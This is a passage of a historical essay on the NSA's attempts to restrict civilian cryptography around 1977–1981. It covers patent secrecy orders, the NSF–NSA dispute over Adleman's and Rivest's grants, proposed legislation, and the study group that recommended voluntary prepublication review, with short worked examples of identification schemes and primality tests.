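The committee did not accept the excuse. It pointed out that the Act made the head of an agency responsible, so an unjustified order could not be blamed on a subordinate's mistake.

It was also unclear whether the NSA should have seen the application. When the government has a property interest in an invention, the Act lets the agency holding that interest decide whether to ask for secrecy. The Science Foundation had paid for Davida's research and normally encouraged publication. The committee thought sending such applications to other agencies defied the plain meaning of the law, but conceded that nobody had settled whether the limited rights the government acquires through a grant count as a property interest. A Patent Office official testified that his office would impose a secrecy order in such a case if the NSA asked for one.

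### Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

The Seattle group had no university affiliation or federal grant. They worked evenings and weekends with their own money, according to *Data Privacy*, a sympathetic article by Sylvia Sanders in Reason. Sanders names four inventors: Carl Nicolai, William Raike, David Miller and Carl Quale. The House committee lists only the first three as filing the patent application, and Wallerstein also mentions three engineers. Quale may have helped build the device without being named as an inventor on the application.

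Their Phasorphone was meant for citizens' band and marine radio, and they could adapt it for telephones. An ordinary radio signal stays at a known frequency, so anyone can tune in. The Phasorphone, a form of spread-spectrum radio, used a waveform that varied in a seemingly random pattern, and only a receiver following the same pattern in step could recover the speech. Nicolai had got the idea from a 1960 article by Alfred Pfanstiehl in *Analog* magazine.

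The inventors applied for a patent on 20 October 1977, and the secrecy order came the following April. The request had divided the NSA's staff. The reader commenting under Schneier's article quoted the agency's declassified history, which records that neither the research and engineering directorate nor the communications security side thought the invention needed to be secret. Howard Rosenblum, the deputy director for communications security, argued that so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems were already public that it was too late to restrict the technology. The operations directorate, which did the eavesdropping, considered the device potentially dangerous and wanted an order. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

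This time the director himself approved the order, despite having heard a good argument against it, so no middle-level employee was to blame. He later told the House committee that officials working under the Act had to decide quickly. His caution is understandable if he thought only about how a mistake would affect the NSA. An unnecessary order must have seemed to mean only a few letters for the agency, while a scrambler in the wrong hands might deprive it of intelligence.

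Sanders suggests that the Phasorphone's low price was the real concern. Devices with comparable security already existed but cost several thousand dollars, while the inventors expected to sell theirs for $200. This explanation fits the NSA's fear that better equipment would gradually spread, though the agency never confirmed it. When the inventors asked for its reasons, Daniel Silver, the NSA's general counsel, replied that the reasons were classified.

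The inventors could not market the device, and had to request a permit before describing it to the consultant they had hired in Washington. For a time the Patent Office told them the Army was responsible for the secrecy order. The consultant later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy.

After their private appeals failed, the inventors went to Deborah Shapley of *Science*, who had helped to expose Joseph Meyer's employer a year earlier. Her article appeared on 8 September 1978, and the Associated Press then covered the story. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington state, who had written to the NSA in June, asked the Secretary of Commerce to give the inventors a hearing. They never got one, but the order was lifted on 11 October. The NSA said the danger was less severe than it had thought.

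By then the inventors had only a few days left to apply for foreign patents, and they could afford to file only in Canada. They had spent $33,000 developing the device and, by the time of Sanders's article, another $30,000 on lawyers. They received their American patent in February 1980. Inman remarked that the order had been good for business, since buyers could conclude that any scrambler the NSA wanted to restrict was worth having. The order probably did advertise the device, which the NSA had hoped to keep off the market.

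### Whether patenting differs from publishing

Inman defended the Davida order by distinguishing patents from papers. If Davida had chosen to publish in academic journals, he said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". He implied that Davida had put profit before academic freedom and so had little reason to complain about the rules that came with seeking a patent.

This argument has some merit. Nobody has to apply for a patent, and someone who asks the government for a monopoly can expect conditions. The Act also left Davida's colleagues free to publish whatever they had discovered independently.

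Davida, who was later the only member of an academic panel to oppose voluntary review, replied that most of any profit would go to the university. Wisconsin could spend the money on research and depend less on state and federal funding, which would increase academic freedom.

The House committee answered more broadly that patenting is a way of publishing, though scientists usually publish in journals. The Act forced an outside inventor either to give up ownership of his idea so he could talk about it, or to apply for a patent and risk losing both ownership and the right to talk. If the government could also block papers, it would have a claim on every cryptographic idea in the country.

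Inman's argument also weakens the case for the order. The government could have refused Davida a patent without forbidding him to speak, so the only good reason to silence him was that the information was dangerous. But it would have been just as dangerous in a journal, where foreign cryptographers would have read it. If Davida could lawfully have published the same design there, the order protected the country only against inventors who applied for patents. Inman seems to have recognised this gap, since he soon sought new powers that would cover papers as well.

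Nicolai's group responded by not applying for a patent on their next device, Cryptext, which they developed while waiting for the earlier patent. It was an encryption device about the size of a cigarette packet that plugged into a home computer. To make the design very expensive to copy, they removed the identifying numbers from the components and embedded the components in epoxy. They began selling Cryptext for $299 in 1979.

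Keeping the design out of print would have pleased officials who worried about publication, but it did nothing to limit the spread of cheap encryption, because customers could use Cryptext without knowing how it worked. In January 1980 the State Department warned the company that it needed a licence to export the device, and the inventors decided not to sell it abroad.

### The Israeli identification scheme

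In the third case, the NSA was probably on the inventors' side. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, worked at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had devised a way for someone to prove her identity without revealing the secret that proved it. A dishonest shop employee who checks an ordinary password or card number can use it later, but their method gives the shop nothing it could reuse.

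In a simplified example with small numbers, everyone uses 77, which is 7 × 11, though in a real system nobody would know the two primes. The customer's secret is 10. She publishes 23, the remainder when 10² = 100 is divided by 77.

To prove that she knows the secret, she picks a random number, say 15. Its square, 225, leaves a remainder of 71, which she sends to the shop. The shop then tosses a coin.

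- On heads, she must reveal her random number, 15. The shop squares it and checks that the remainder is 71.
- On tails, she must reveal the random number times her secret. That is 150, which leaves 73. The shop squares 73 and gets a remainder of 16. It then multiplies 71 by her public number, 23, and again gets a remainder of 16.

An impostor can prepare a number that will pass on heads or one that will pass on tails, but cannot prepare for both without knowing the secret. He has an even chance of surviving each round, and less than a one in a million chance of surviving twenty. The shop sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number it never learns, so it cannot work out the secret. To find 10 from 23, it would have to take a square root in this arithmetic, which for large numbers is as hard as finding the two primes. The actual scheme uses several secrets at once,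 so it needs fewer rounds.

The method identifies people and does not encrypt their messages, so it offered foreign governments little help in hiding from the NSA. But the inventors applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986, and their application mentioned potential military uses. According to Landau, this mention obliged the Patent Office to show the application to all the defence agencies. At the Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on 6 January 1987. Under the order, the inventors had to warn every American they had told about the research of the penalties, and give the Commissioner the names of all the foreigners they had told.

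The list would have been very long, because the three had lectured on the method throughout the summer of 1986, at home, in Europe and in America, including at the international congress of mathematicians in Berkeley and a large cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. They had also submitted a paper to a computer science conference in New York. Shamir wrote to its organisers about the order, which required them to destroy their copies, and asked for advice.

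As word spread, several computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter preparing a story telephoned the NSA, and within two days the order was lifted. Shamir did not hear officially for another month and a half. The NSA would not comment, but he was convinced that it had intervened, and he thanked its staff when he presented his paper that May.

The official reason for lifting the order was that the inventors were not Americans. Defense Department spokesmen told Landau that the Army would not have requested it if its reviewers had known the inventors' nationality or known that the work was already public. Landau thought the order would probably have been lifted even without the NSA's help. She suspected that the agency wanted to protect its improved relations with researchers, many of whom were by then sending it their papers.

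### Why the orders did not last

In all three cases the order arrived about six months after the application, partly because the law let applicants file abroad without permission if six months passed without an order. Before the order arrived, the Patent Office kept the application confidential, but the inventor was free to tell anyone. A company hoping to sell a product might keep quiet for that long, but academics give talks, circulate drafts and apply for grants, so the order was likely to come too late to keep their work secret.

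The Act could work much better on research that was already secret. During the war, Otto Halpern helped develop a coating that made objects hard to detect by radar, working under a government contract and very strict security. In October 1945 a government analyst recommended continued secrecy, noting that Germany had tried to achieve the same result and largely failed. Halpern's application stayed under an order until 1959, and he received $305,000 for the government's use of the invention. The order in his case closed one remaining way for the information to get out, but after Davida's report and Shamir's lectures, an order had no comparable secret to protect.

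Only publicity made an agency defend its decision. No judge reviewed the secrecy orders, and the Patent Office had to issue them when an agency asked. A newspaper story or a senator's letter brought a case to the attention of an official senior enough to drop it. By then the NSA's position was weak. Davida's and Shamir's work had already circulated, and although Nicolai's design had not, two NSA directorates had said from the start that the technique was too well known to suppress.

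These cases are also the ones most likely to become known, because an inventor who obeys an order and tells nobody leaves little trace. The record therefore makes secrecy orders look easier to defeat than they probably were. David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney and inventor, came under an order in March 1956 after applying to patent an explosive that used rubber as a binder. He had been negotiating with the United Mine Workers to finance its production, and he testified that the order ended the union's interest. The order lasted just over a year. When Moore testified to the House committee in 1980, at age 102, he still did not know which agency had requested it.

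The NSA became more careful after 1978. Inman told the committee that a board of the agency's most senior and experienced staff now had to agree before it requested an order. The committee wanted Congress to go further and require agency heads to make each request personally. It also wanted Congress to consider letting the Commissioner of Patents refuse requests. The Act is still regularly used. The reader commenting under Schneier's article cited 5,915 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2020, well above the number in 1980.

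## The dispute over who would fund cryptography research

Secrecy orders did not apply to professors who never sought patents, but those professors still needed research funding. Much of it came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that supports basic research in American universities. If the NSA could influence which cryptography projects the NSF funded, or on what terms, it would have less need to stop papers later. The two agencies had argued about this since 1977, and the dispute became public in August 1980, when the NSF declined to fund part of the research of Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher.

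### The claim that only the NSA could pay

In June 1975 a scientist who held a Foundation grant and also worked with the NSA told a Foundation official that the NSA had "sole statutory authority" to fund cryptography research and that the law barred other agencies from supporting it. The official, Fred Weingarten, managed grants for computer research, some of it very close to cryptography. On 13 June he asked the Foundation's lawyers whether he was breaking the law, and told them he would hold up any new grant in the field until they replied.

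They replied six days later. Jesse Lasken of the general counsel's office could find no such statute, and the NSA's lawyers did not know of one either. Lasken thought executive orders might give the NSA authority over some of the government's own coded transmissions, but that had nothing to do with supporting research. Nothing in the correspondence shows that the NSA had prompted the scientist to make the claim. The rumour had held up new grants for nearly a week, and it could have done so for much longer if Weingarten had not asked to see the law.

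On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and John Pasta, the director of the Foundation's division of mathematical and computer sciences. Boak also lectured newcomers to the NSA about the dangers of academic research. According to Weingarten's note of the meeting, the visitors suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work, and that the Foundation was acting outside it. Weingarten answered that he had checked nearly two years earlier and that no such directive covered research. The visitors dropped the subject, though they remarked offhand that they would have to get a law passed.

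### The terms of review

Corry and Boak also wanted to "coordinate" with the Foundation, though Weingarten noted that they did not define the word very well. He agreed to send them any cryptography proposals he received, but he would not accept secret reviews, meaning those of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

His condition followed from how the Foundation chose its grants. It sent each proposal to experts, who judged its scientific quality, and applicants could ask for copies of the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. An NSA reviewer could therefore criticise the mathematics as freely as anyone else, but if he objected that the results would be dangerous, the applicant could read the objection. The NSA had already refused to tell Martin Hellman which topics to avoid, and explaining why a particular proposal was dangerous would have revealed more than a list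 of topics.

The two sides soon disagreed about what they had settled. On 11 May Corry wrote to thank Pasta for his willingness to cooperate in considering the "security implications" of grant applications. Pasta told his superiors that he had agreed to no such thing and did not feel qualified to do it. He had agreed only to use NSA people as reviewers, so that they would know what was going on and could comment on technical quality. In November he wrote to Corry to make this clear. The Foundation would send the NSA copies of proposals for information, treat any comment as an ordinary review and keep it on file. (Wallerstein dates the visit to May 1977 and Pasta's letter to November 1980, but the letters themselves give April and November 1977.)

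Weingarten added what he called a strictly personal view to his note. He thought the NSA feared that public research would compromise some of its work, and also wanted to keep control of secure communications as banks and electronic mail came to need them. He wrote that people well above "peanuts like me" should decide whether such an agency should have a say in the security of banking and the mail. In the meantime, he wanted all dealings with the NSA to be formal, with no private understandings about particular projects.

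### The proposal that the NSA missed

By the time Corry and Boak asked for a larger part in reviewing grants, the NSA had already reviewed the most important proposal, Ronald Rivest's application for the NSF grant that helped pay for his work on RSA. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, dates the announcement of RSA to April 1977, the month of their visit. Johnson complains in his NSA history that the proposal's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", so the reviewers sent it back without comment. Corrigan-Gibbs takes this to mean that the NSA would have tried to stop the grant if it had understood what Rivest would do with the money. That seems a fair reading, although the NSF might well have ignored the attempt.

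Clearer wording might not have helped. A research proposal describes a question, and Rivest could hardly have described a cipher that he and his colleagues had not yet invented. Parts of RSA also came from work with no obvious connection to codes. Using the cipher requires two large prime numbers, and therefore a quick way to test whether a number is prime. Landau traces the methods for doing this to pure mathematics of the 1970s, including a test by Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen.

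Their test relies on a property of primes. Take an odd prime n, raise any smaller whole number to the power (n − 1)/2, and divide by n. The remainder is always either 1 or n − 1. With n = 17 and the number 2, for example:

2⁸ = 256 = 15 × 17 + 1

The remainder is 1, as it should be for a prime. Now try 33, the product of 3 and 11:

2¹⁶ = 65,536 = 1,985 × 33 + 31

A prime would have left a remainder of 1 or 32, so the calculation shows that 33 is not prime without finding either factor. The full test also calculates separately which of the two remainders a prime would leave. A number that is not prime fails the test for at least half of the numbers one might try, so its chance of passing twenty random trials is less than one in a million.

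A security reviewer who read a proposal for this research in 1974 would have seen number theory. He would have had to guess that somebody would soon build a cipher on the fact that recognising primes is quick but factoring is slow. Corry conceded part of this difficulty in his letter to Pasta, accepting that the Foundation could not always tell where basic research might lead, "particularly in higher mathematics". The NSA had better cryptographers than the Foundation, but they could not predict results either. To be sure of catching RSA at this stage, they would have had to treat a good deal of harmless number theory as suspect.

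The NSA responded by seeking more screening. The Office of Naval Research had also funded Rivest's work, and Admiral Inman got its head to promise to coordinate all such grants with the NSA in future. This was closer to what Corry and Boak had wanted from the Foundation. It also made the NSA's influence much harder to trace. Corrigan-Gibbs points out that funding agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders can't easily judge how many grants the NSA affected.

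### Atkinson's suggestion

The idea that the NSA should itself fund open research seems to have come from the Foundation. In September 1978, a few days after a briefing on the NSA's work, the Foundation's director, Richard Atkinson, wrote to Inman and suggested that the NSA start a small programme of unclassified university grants, worth perhaps $2–3 million. People at the briefing had asked what the Foundation should do if research it supported began to touch on sensitive areas, and the only answer they had found was to keep the NSA informed.

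He was following a common division of labour, in which the Foundation supports science in general and a "mission agency" such as the Navy supports research useful for its own job. When a mission agency took up a subject, the Foundation could often spend less on it. Atkinson expected that if the NSA began to fund the work likely to interest it, the Foundation's support would "undoubtedly be shifted" elsewhere. He thought this would help prevent future problems.

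A cryptographer who disliked the NSA's terms could still apply to the Foundation, but that option would be worth less if the Foundation was moving its money out of the field. Atkinson's letter proposed unclassified research, so he presumably expected the scientists to publish, but he did not say what would happen if the NSA later changed its mind about a result.

Inman called the proposal "most attractive". He promised to finish some preparatory work by mid-October, and in late December Atkinson wrote again to ask how it was going. The correspondence that the Foundation later gave to Congress ends with that letter. According to Wallerstein, the two agencies never held meetings on the programme, and the NSA did not make its first grant until fiscal year 1982.

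### The calls to Adleman

On 14 August 1980 Bruce Barnes called Adleman, who worked at MIT and the University of Southern California, and told him that the Foundation would not fund parts of his new proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes, who worked for the Foundation, said it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called and explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work instead.

Gina Kolata reported the calls in *Science*, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Kolata wrote that the Foundation had apparently never before refused a researcher money for reasons unrelated to the merit of his proposal.

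Landau reports that the Foundation was still willing to support Adleman's research on chip design and on the complexity of problems in number theory, but not his research on cryptography or related problems. Number theory and cryptography would have been hard to separate, because RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, which is a problem in number theory. Adleman had also just helped to devise a new test for prime numbers, which could count as either subject. Rivest told Kolata he was shocked. He feared that the NSA was moving the boundary of cryptography in a way that would interfere with basic computer science.

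Adleman turned the NSA down, telling Kolata, "In the present climate, I would not accept funds from the NSA." He wondered whether the agency would cut off his money if he refused to let it classify his work, and he believed he would have no due process if that happened. He had applied to the Foundation, and he called its dealings with the NSA a "very frightening collusion between agencies".

Inman gave Kolata a much more ordinary explanation, that the NSA was ready to start its own grants and the proposals from Adleman and Rivest looked like good first candidates. The Foundation had not decided how to respond, so it had offered Adleman money for the part of his proposal that did not interest the NSA. Rivest's case was less urgent because he had applied a year early by mistake. Landau confirms that the Foundation had always stepped aside when a mission agency wanted to fund a proposal.

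But Inman had given the Foundation another reason in letters that July and August. According to Wallerstein, he wrote that the NSA had reviewed both proposals and decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. He may well have wanted to fund good mathematics too, but an agency that held this view was unlikely to pay for the research and then let Adleman publish whatever he found. Adleman's fear of classification was reasonable, though he seems not to have seen the letters when he formed it.

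### Whether the NSA put pressure on the Foundation

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already looked into the NSA's influence on grants. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which cleared the agency over Joseph Meyer's letter, also found that the NSA had not pressed the National Science Foundation to withhold money from cryptography. Some NSA officials had expressed concern about certain grants and suggested that the agency review proposals. The Foundation had agreed, according to the summary, because it believed no other part of the government had the necessary expertise. The committee recommended that the two agencies discuss including the NSA in the Foundation's peer review.

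The House committee that investigated secrecy orders read the same correspondence and the later letters in 1980, and was less trusting. It thought the NSA had sent the Foundation a message "in bureaucratic code" that the Foundation was still struggling to decipher. The committee had little doubt about what the NSA intended. It also noticed that the memos by Weingarten and Pasta gave a different picture of the Foundation's reasons for accepting NSA reviewers.

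The Senate committee was probably right about the results, since the correspondence up to April 1978 contains no case in which the Foundation turned down a cryptography proposal because of the NSA. But "no pressure" seems a poor description of a meeting in which two officials told Weingarten, a grant manager, that he was defying a presidential directive, then dropped the matter when he said he had checked. Weingarten could resist because he had happened to consult the lawyers in 1975. A manager who had not might have quietly stopped making the grants, and a committee would have found no refusals.

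The House committee had the advantage of writing after the Adleman affair. Its remark about a coded message is a little unfair to the Foundation's staff, since Weingarten had understood the NSA's wishes well enough in the spring of 1977. The remark also places too much of the responsibility on the NSA alone. Atkinson himself had proposed shifting research that interested the NSA towards NSA funding, and the calls to Adleman were an early and clumsy attempt to do so.

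### The 60-day clause

After the publicity, the Foundation decided to keep funding cryptography but to add conditions. It had no power to classify information. Under Executive Order 12065, if an employee or contractor of an agency without that power produced information that seemed to need classification, the agency had to send it to one that could classify it. In November 1980 the acting director, Donald Langenberg, wrote to *Science* and *Nature* that the Foundation would keep supporting the field, coordinate with the NSA, and make sure its reporting rules let it meet this duty.

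Langenberg's policy covered every science the Foundation funded. The Christian Science Monitor's *A threat to US research freedom?* called this far more serious than the dispute over cryptography, because scientists had never had a chance to debate it. Langenberg had said that classification would be rare and that he did not expect any, but the article objected to the possibility itself.

The Foundation approved Adleman's proposal on 9 December 1980. The award letter, which Wallerstein prints, said that the Foundation did not expect basic research to be classified "except in very rare instances". It then set out what Adleman had to do:

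- tell the Foundation immediately about any results that might require classification
- give it the option of reviewing them before he published or circulated them
- hold back publication during the review, provided that the review took no more than 60 days
- help the government to secure all related notes and papers if it classified the results

Sixty days is a short delay by the standards of academic journals, and Adleman no longer had to wait if the reviewers missed the deadline. The last requirement mattered more because it meant a university mathematician could lose the use of his own results, even if he had started from an unclassified question and had never seen a government secret.

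Congress had not authorized the government to impose such restrictions on professors in general, but the Justice Department's 1978 opinion against licensing cryptographic ideas covered only scientists who worked without government support. A scientist who took a grant agreed to its terms in return for the money, and the Foundation could write restrictions into those terms without asking Congress. If he broke them, the Foundation could presumably withhold further money without having to convince a jury that his paper had harmed the country. He might argue that the restrictions were unconstitutional, but to find out he would have to turn down the grant, or accept it and break its terms.

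The clause also avoided the mistake made with Rivest's earlier proposal, because it applied to results and nobody had to guess in advance what the research would discover. But it relied on the grantee to recognise a dangerous result, and Adleman did not know which ciphers the NSA used or had broken. That June, Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, had pointed out that so many systems were in use that almost any concept could count as critical knowledge. On that view, a conscientious grantee would have had to report nearly everything. The clause did not cover cryptographers who worked abroad or had no federal grant.

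### Rivest's grant

When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected to the wording used in Adleman's award. It said the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptography research and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent all its results in the field to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for technical comment.

This gave the NSA an early look at the research but no power to delay it. If the agency saw something alarming, it could only try to persuade the author, and other people would already have copies. The Foundation's clause required the author to wait. The Foundation and MIT eventually negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on 25 September 1981, more than nine months after Adleman. Wallerstein does not give the new wording, so it is unclear how much the Foundation conceded. Rivest had a large university to argue for him, which many grantees would not have.

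In April 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12356, which explicitly required grantees to protect any information they produced that they believed needed classification. The earlier Executive Order 12065 had mentioned employees and contractors, and a professor with a grant was arguably neither. Wallerstein observed that the new order left the first judgement about sensitivity to the researcher.

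Some of the Foundation's advisers worried more about who would fund the research. In July 1981 an advisory subcommittee warned that the NSA might soon dominate the field because the Foundation's budget was limited. According to Landau, it recommended that the Foundation encourage the Department of Commerce to fund cryptography as well, since businesses and private citizens needed protection against tampering with electronic payments. Another civilian funder would have given researchers an alternative if they disliked the NSA's conditions.

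By January 1983 the NSA's programme had funded four grants and made one award jointly with the Foundation. According to Johnson's NSA history, Hellman was one of the first applicants, so not every critic of the agency shared Adleman's reluctance to take its money. The number of cryptology proposals reaching the Foundation had grown by 10 per cent, the same rate as in other areas of theoretical computer science. This is mild evidence that the dispute had not scared researchers away from the subject, though Landau thought it was too early to tell. The figure also doesn't show whether applicants had begun to leave out questions they thought might interest the NSA.

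## How voluntary prepublication review was agreed, 1980–1981

Grant conditions bound only researchers who took federal money. Admiral Inman wanted something that would cover everyone who wrote about codes, and began looking for it soon after he became the NSA's director in July 1977. That autumn and winter he had the agency's scientific advisory board and a committee of senior staff each study public cryptography. According to Johnson, the senior staff gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or try to get companies and academics to comply voluntarily.

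G Group wanted to do nothing but did not persuade the others. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the panel thought the damage was already so serious that the agency had to act. Inman first tried legislation.

### The Cryptologic Information Protection Act

Daniel Silver, the NSA's general counsel, circulated a draft law called the Cryptologic Information Protection Act. It would have created a United States Cryptologic Board with power to restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Invention Secrecy Act carried the same fine but only two years in prison.

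Corrigan-Gibbs writes that NSA documents and Hellman's recollection both point to the Atomic Energy Act as the model. Under that Act, information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", so if a physicist with no government job or grant works out a bomb design at home, the design is classified as soon as he writes it down. A similar rule for cryptography would have spared the NSA most of its arguments with researchers. It would no longer have mattered whether Hellman was exporting anything, whether Davida had applied for a patent, or who was paying Adleman.

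Silver's draft seems to have been milder than its model, since a board would choose what to restrict and the restrictions would expire after five years. That was too short to protect American cipher machines, some of which stayed in service for three decades. It would have helped the eavesdroppers more, because they could read a foreign ministry's messages for as long as it kept using a weak code. But five years could have been ruinous for a doctoral student, whose thesis would be little help in finding a job if nobody was allowed to read it.

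The espionage statutes already included a section on codes. Silver told Congress in 1979 that it made prosecution easier than any other espionage law. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, points out that it covered only classified information, so it did not apply to a professor's own discovery. It also applied only after publication, when the harm was already done, and a trial might expose more secrets than the paper had. A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would have solved the first two problems, though the NSA might still have had to explain its reasons to a jury.

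Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival" and finds no evidence that anyone seriously considered it. Congress and the Carter White House both wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions. At about the time the NSA's senior staff were recommending more control, Carter signed a directive that took some away from the agency. It left the NSA in charge of cryptography that protected information about national defence. The Commerce Department got a new category, "national interest" cryptography, for information that the country wanted to protect for other reasons, such as the details of international currency exchange. Within the department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was to deal with the public. It soon also claimed a say over export policy and relations with academics, and the NSA fought both claims.

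Inman also had opponents in the House of Representatives. Richardson Preyer held hearings on the NSA's interference with academics, and Jack Brooks, who chaired his committee, wanted the Commerce Department to take over more of the agency's protective work. Inman complained to Edward Boland, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, about their draft report. Boland told Brooks to consult the intelligence committee in advance about such matters. Boland was a powerful ally for Inman, but he could do more to shield the NSA from criticism than to pass a new law for it.

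Even a law that passed might not have worked. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the First Amendment would make it hard to stop researchers from speaking, and that if they could not publish, "they'll give 100 talks before they submit it for publication." In 1979 the government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of atomic weapons. A federal judge in Wisconsin upheld the restraint, which suggested that a court might accept prior restraint on cryptography if Congress had authorised it. But then somebody else published the information and the government asked for the order to be lifted, so the article was delayed by less than a year.

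### Inman's visit to California

Inman believed from the start that he would have to win over academics even if he got his law. He was also curious about why young researchers cared so much about encryption, which he could not understand. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the main buyers in the 1970s were governments and that "the only other people early on" were drug dealers. The NSA already built good systems for the American government and had no wish to help drug dealers.

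Inman went to California to ask them, visiting Berkeley, Stanford and several companies. The Stanford researchers told him that businesses were connecting their computers and would need cryptography that the government was not going to provide. Inman says the NSA was not yet paying attention to this problem. That is a little surprising, since the agency had just helped design the DES, a cipher for the government's unclassified computer data, but it had done so at another department's request. He still disliked the idea of strong encryption being sold, especially abroad.

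At Berkeley he met with hostile faculty members. For an hour, in his words, "it was a dialogue of the deaf." Then Michael Heyman, a vice chancellor, asked his colleagues what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth and national security really was in danger. According to Johnson, the mood changed at once and the two sides began to discuss compromises.

The faculty could not check Inman's claim without seeing secrets that he could not show them, and this would have ended the conversation if Heyman had not found a way round it. Treating the claim as a supposition let them discuss remedies without first deciding whether to believe Inman. The risk was that people might later forget it had been a supposition.

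The faculty wanted an intermediary whom both sides could trust. Inman took the idea to Richard Atkinson, the director of the National Science Foundation. Atkinson suggested the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, and agreed that the Foundation would pay if the Council took the job.

### Going public

In October 1978 *Science* published an interview with Inman by Deborah Shapley, who had already reported on Meyer's letter and the Seattle voice scrambler. The headline described Inman as seeking a "dialogue" with academics. Pierce cites the interview as evidence of a firmer aim, uniform review of cryptography research before publication. Inman probably wanted both. He was open to discussing how the NSA would see papers in advance, but much more reluctant to give up seeing them.

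Inman made the case at more length in January 1979 (Pierce says March), in a speech to the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. Johnson calls it the first public speech by an NSA director. Inman said that academic freedom and national security were in conflict, and that both sides should try to resolve the conflict together. He said the government might have to let most technology circulate freely and act only in the hardest cases. But he also said that some people worried the government had too much power over private work on codes. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, quotes his reply: "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little."

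He also admitted that the arms export rules (ITAR) were ambiguous, that people could read them as requiring government review of scholarly papers published inside the United States, and that this might inhibit researchers. He did not say that this reading was wrong, although the Justice Department had told the White House the previous May that such a requirement would be unconstitutional.

One part of the speech has aged badly. Critics had accused the NSA of weakening the DES, and Inman called the allegation "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs reports that declassified documents show this was misleading at best, because the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they had settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys that an attacker has to try:

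- 64 bits give 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion keys
- 56 bits give 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion
- 48 bits give 2⁴⁸, or about 280,000 billion

The compromise therefore made the cipher 256 times faster to search than it would have been with the longer key, but 256 times slower than the NSA had wanted. Inman may have told himself that shortening the key was different from tampering with the design. But he was asking academics to believe in a danger he could not prove to them, and documents later showed that he had misled them in the same speech.

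### The Study Group

The American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, a committee of professors, in 1980 with the Foundation's money. The group had to reach an answer before the government had agreed on its own position. In December 1979 a subcommittee of the National Security Council had asked the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce to propose a national policy on cryptography. NTIA listed some of the questions still open, including whether the government had legal authority for various controls and, if not, whether it should. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, was about to settle the dispute between Commerce and the Pentagon when the 1980 election came, and Carter's staff left it to the Reagan administration.

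According to Wallerstein, the group had nine members. They included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, some university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. Hellman, whom the agency's staff had wanted to silence, took part, as did Davida, whom the agency had briefly silenced with a secrecy order. The group's task was to satisfy the NSA without unduly hampering research or infringing the First Amendment. Pierce thought this might be impossible.

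The members neither sought nor received security clearances. Wallerstein gives no reason, but clearance would have had drawbacks. A cleared member would have had to promise to keep what he learned secret, and might then have had trouble publishing his own research on related subjects. He could have told his colleagues that the danger was real but not why, and Inman had already told them that much. Other researchers might also have suspected him of serving the NSA's interests.

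Working without security clearances kept the members independent but left them unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. At first they did not want national security to limit the options they considered. They eventually accepted the need for some restraint as a "working hypothesis", roughly as Heyman had proposed at Berkeley.

The NSA, meanwhile, still wanted compulsory restrictions. In May 1980 its general counsel sent the group a memorandum and a copy of Inman's speech. Over the following meetings, Pierce writes, the agency told the members that it believed ITAR already authorised prior restraint on cryptography papers. It also told them that the Justice Department disagreed, and proposed a new law to replace ITAR. Silver's bill had made no progress two years earlier, but this time there was a chance that academics would endorse a statute.

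Wallerstein describes a mandatory scheme under which authors would have had to submit all papers on cryptography to the NSA, which would have decided what counted as cryptography. Pierce describes two versions of the agency's proposal, one relying on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Both would have covered papers "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", and both mentioned some kind of review by the courts. Under either version, it would have been a crime to publish such a paper without a licence from the NSA, so a cautious author would have had to ask permission even under the second.

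"Discernible" harm was a low standard. The NSA feared, among other things, that academics would gradually educate foreign governments, and almost any good paper on breaking codes would do that to some degree. An official could honestly have found discernible harm in most such papers.

The group rejected both the law and the use of ITAR. According to Wallerstein, it did so because it had not been able to assess clearly whether secrecy was necessary, and because it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. The first reason seems to me the stronger objection, because redrafting the law would not have answered it. A committee can hardly recommend prison for its colleagues when the need for secrecy is unproven, though it can still ask them to cooperate voluntarily.

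### How the review was to work

The group recommended a trial of a voluntary system, with these steps:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then decide which areas of research the system covered.
2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts.
3. An author who agreed would send the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
4. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, "to the extent feasible", any changes, deletions or delay that it wanted.
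5. An author who disagreed could ask a committee of five to look at the case. The NSA's director would appoint two of its members and the President's science adviser the other three.
6. Neither the author nor the journal had to take part, or to accept any restriction that the NSA proposed.

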